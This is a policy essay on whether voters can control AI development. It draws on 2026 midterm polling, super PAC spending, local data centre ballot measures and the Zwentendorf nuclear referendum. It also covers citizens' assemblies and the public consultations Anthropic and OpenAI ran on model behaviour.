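An election can change who makes the law, but a vote for a candidate is also a vote on taxes, abortion and many other issues. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in an October poll that let voters name any issue, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important in deciding their vote.

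After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, pollsters disagreed about how much AI had mattered. A Republican pollster quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%, but in NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. NBC's question did not make voters choose a single issue. Someone angry about electricity bills could name the cost of living as their top issue and still call data centres a major factor, as Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) more or less argues.

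Even a small group of voters can matter in a close race. If 3% of voters chose a candidate based only on the issue of AI, and two thirds of them backed the same candidate instead of splitting evenly, that candidate's margin would improve by one percentage point.

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $72.3 million on AI in the midterms. Groups that wanted lighter rules spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stricter rules or less industry power spent $44.4 million. People with a stake in frontier AI paid for much of both campaigns. Leading the Future, the main industry network, received $25 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, and $25 million from each of two venture capitalists. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the pro-safety network Public First.

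Leading the Future backed Republicans in three competitive races, and all three lost. Its biggest bet was in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), where the winner had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". Two groups campaigned against candidates they considered too close to the industry, and all of those candidates lost.

These results mostly followed party, even though they look like a triumph for the industry's critics. Gage lists nine candidates backed by Public First. All four Democrats won, and four of the five Republicans lost. If AI had decided these races, the pro-safety Republicans should have done better. All but one of the candidates the two groups attacked were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The exception, Jimmy Gomez of California, is harder to explain by party.

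Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost as "AI boosters". That would be informative only if boosters were a smaller share of the Republicans who kept their seats. Reason magazine notes that Democrats who focused their advertising on data centres tended to do worse than those who did not. This might be because Republicans had turned against data centres too, or because Democrats in difficult races were more likely to try the message.

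The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, and this view fits the evidence better. But Hashim argues that the election made strong AI legislation much more likely. Trump would still have to sign it, or two thirds of each house would have to override his veto. If Democrats end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives, the top of Hashim's early estimate, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto.

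Voters gave a much clearer answer when they could vote on data centres directly, which let them oppose one without changing party. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Mills quotes the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, who saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions.

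### The reactor that Austria never switched on

Austria has put a potentially catastrophic technology to a national vote. In 1972 it began building a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, near Vienna. The government held public debates in 1976 and 1977 to win people over, but the debates also gave opponents an audience. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, wanted to settle the dispute before the 1979 election. Parliament passed a law that would let the finished plant open, and put that law to a referendum, so the result was binding.

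On 5 November 1978, 50.47% voted against, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some conservatives who had nothing against nuclear power probably voted no to get rid of him. He stayed on and won the next election with an even larger majority.

Parliament banned nuclear power that December. The plant's owners lost their investment, and a coal-fired power station was built nearby, which was no better for public health. A 1980 petition to open the plant gathered more than 400,000 signatures but failed. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 ended any realistic chance of reversing the ban, and Austria added it to the constitution in 1999. A very narrow vote therefore kept Austria from using a valuable technology for decades, even though the plant had already been paid for.

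The Zwentendorf vote was unusually simple because people only had to decide whether one plant should open. When the question is more complicated, whoever writes it has a lot of influence over the answer. In 1980, Sweden held an advisory referendum with three options, all of which would eventually phase out nuclear power, so nobody could vote to keep it permanently. Parliament then aimed to close every reactor by 2010, but several are still running. A referendum on "pausing AI" could be just as unclear unless it specified which models it covered, what would end the pause and who would enforce it.

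The United States has no national referendum, but Californians can put a law on the state ballot by collecting enough signatures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California. Congress could override such a law, and companies would have plenty of money to fight it. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a successful California ballot measure that let them avoid treating their drivers as employees.

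### Citizens drawn by lot

A citizens' assembly gives a small group time to study a question before answering it. The organisers usually invite thousands of randomly chosen households, then draw the members by lot from those who accept, adjusting the draw so the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. Over several weekends, the members question experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations.

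*New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (Reber, 2025) describes these assemblies as mainly European and mostly about climate change. It adds that senior American officials showed little interest in such proposals under either Trump or Biden.

A few assemblies have discussed AI. In 2023 a panel of 11 British people followed the events around the government's AI safety summit and recommended a global governing body for AI that would include citizens. In early 2024, 60 randomly chosen Belgians spent three weekends discussing what the European Union should do about AI, and like the British panel, they could only give advice.

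Taiwan's government went further in March 2024, when it texted 200,000 people about online scams, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. About 450 people then discussed the problem online. They wanted platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements and to share responsibility for victims' losses. Parliament passed a law along these lines in July. Parliament didn't have to follow the proposals, but the government had asked about a problem it already wanted to solve.

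An obvious weakness of assemblies is that nobody elects their members. The organisers also choose the experts and the question, and people who accept the invitation may differ from those who don't. Ireland dealt with the first problem by combining an assembly with a referendum. An assembly of 99 citizens studied abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended changing the constitution. A parliamentary committee examined their proposals, and in 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. For AI, an assembly could similarly recommend the conditions for development, and the whole electorate could accept or reject them.

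### When companies ask the public

AI companies have also consulted the public, mainly about how their models should behave. In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic had roughly 1,000 Americans, a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography, draw up a list of principles. Abiri notes that this list emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more than Anthropic's own did. Anthropic was not obliged to use the public's list for later versions of Claude.

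In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, but said it did not intend the results to bind its decisions. It later created a team to collect public input. In 2025, it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should respond, and changed some of its published rules as a result.

These consultations were better than asking nobody, and they changed at least a few rules. But they gave participants no way to refuse or even delay the next model.

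| | The question | Who answered | Could they refuse the project? | Was the answer binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwentendorf, 1978 | Should a finished reactor open? | 3.2 million voters | Yes | Yes |
| US data centre measures, 2026 | Should local rules restrict or help construction? | Voters in 41 contests | Often, but only locally | In some places |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | What should the EU do about AI? | 60 people | No | No |
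| Taiwanese assembly, 2024 | How should platforms prevent scams? | About 450 people | No | No, but a law followed |
| Anthropic, 2023 | What principles should an AI follow? | About 1,000 people | No | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | How should its models respond? | More than 1,000 people | No | No |

### Ignorance, delay and other countries

Many voters know too little about AI to estimate its danger themselves, and some will vote on something else, as Kreisky's opponents probably did. But voters can leave that estimate to experts, whom an assembly can question, and decide only how much danger to accept. Studying a technology doesn't necessarily make people more hostile to it. The Cambridge residents who studied recombinant DNA research approved it.

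Voting is also slow. Ireland took about 18 months from its assembly's first meeting on abortion to the referendum, and a frontier developer might release several new models in that time. Holding a referendum on each one would make little sense. Voters could instead approve general rules, such as the level of danger at which a company must stop, and leave a regulator to apply them. If a decision can't wait for such rules, a government can order a temporary halt while people deliberate, as Cambridge did.

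The hardest problem is that one country's vote does not bind another. After Austria rejected nuclear power, Czechoslovakia began building a nuclear plant at Temelín, near the Austrian border, and the Czech Republic started it up in 2000 despite Austrian protests. Austria got a promise of extra safety reviews, but its voters were still exposed to much the same kind of accident they had tried to avoid.

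An American vote on AI would have more effect than Austria's vote on nuclear power, because several of the leading developers are American, but it could not stop a Chinese company. Americans seem to care about competing with China, but not above everything else. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 80% told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

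A ballot question could account for this problem by asking whether to halt the most dangerous development only if other leading countries do the same and inspectors can verify that they have. A yes vote would give American negotiators something to offer China without committing the United States to stop alone. The vote would not give Chinese citizens a say, and their government would have to agree on their behalf.
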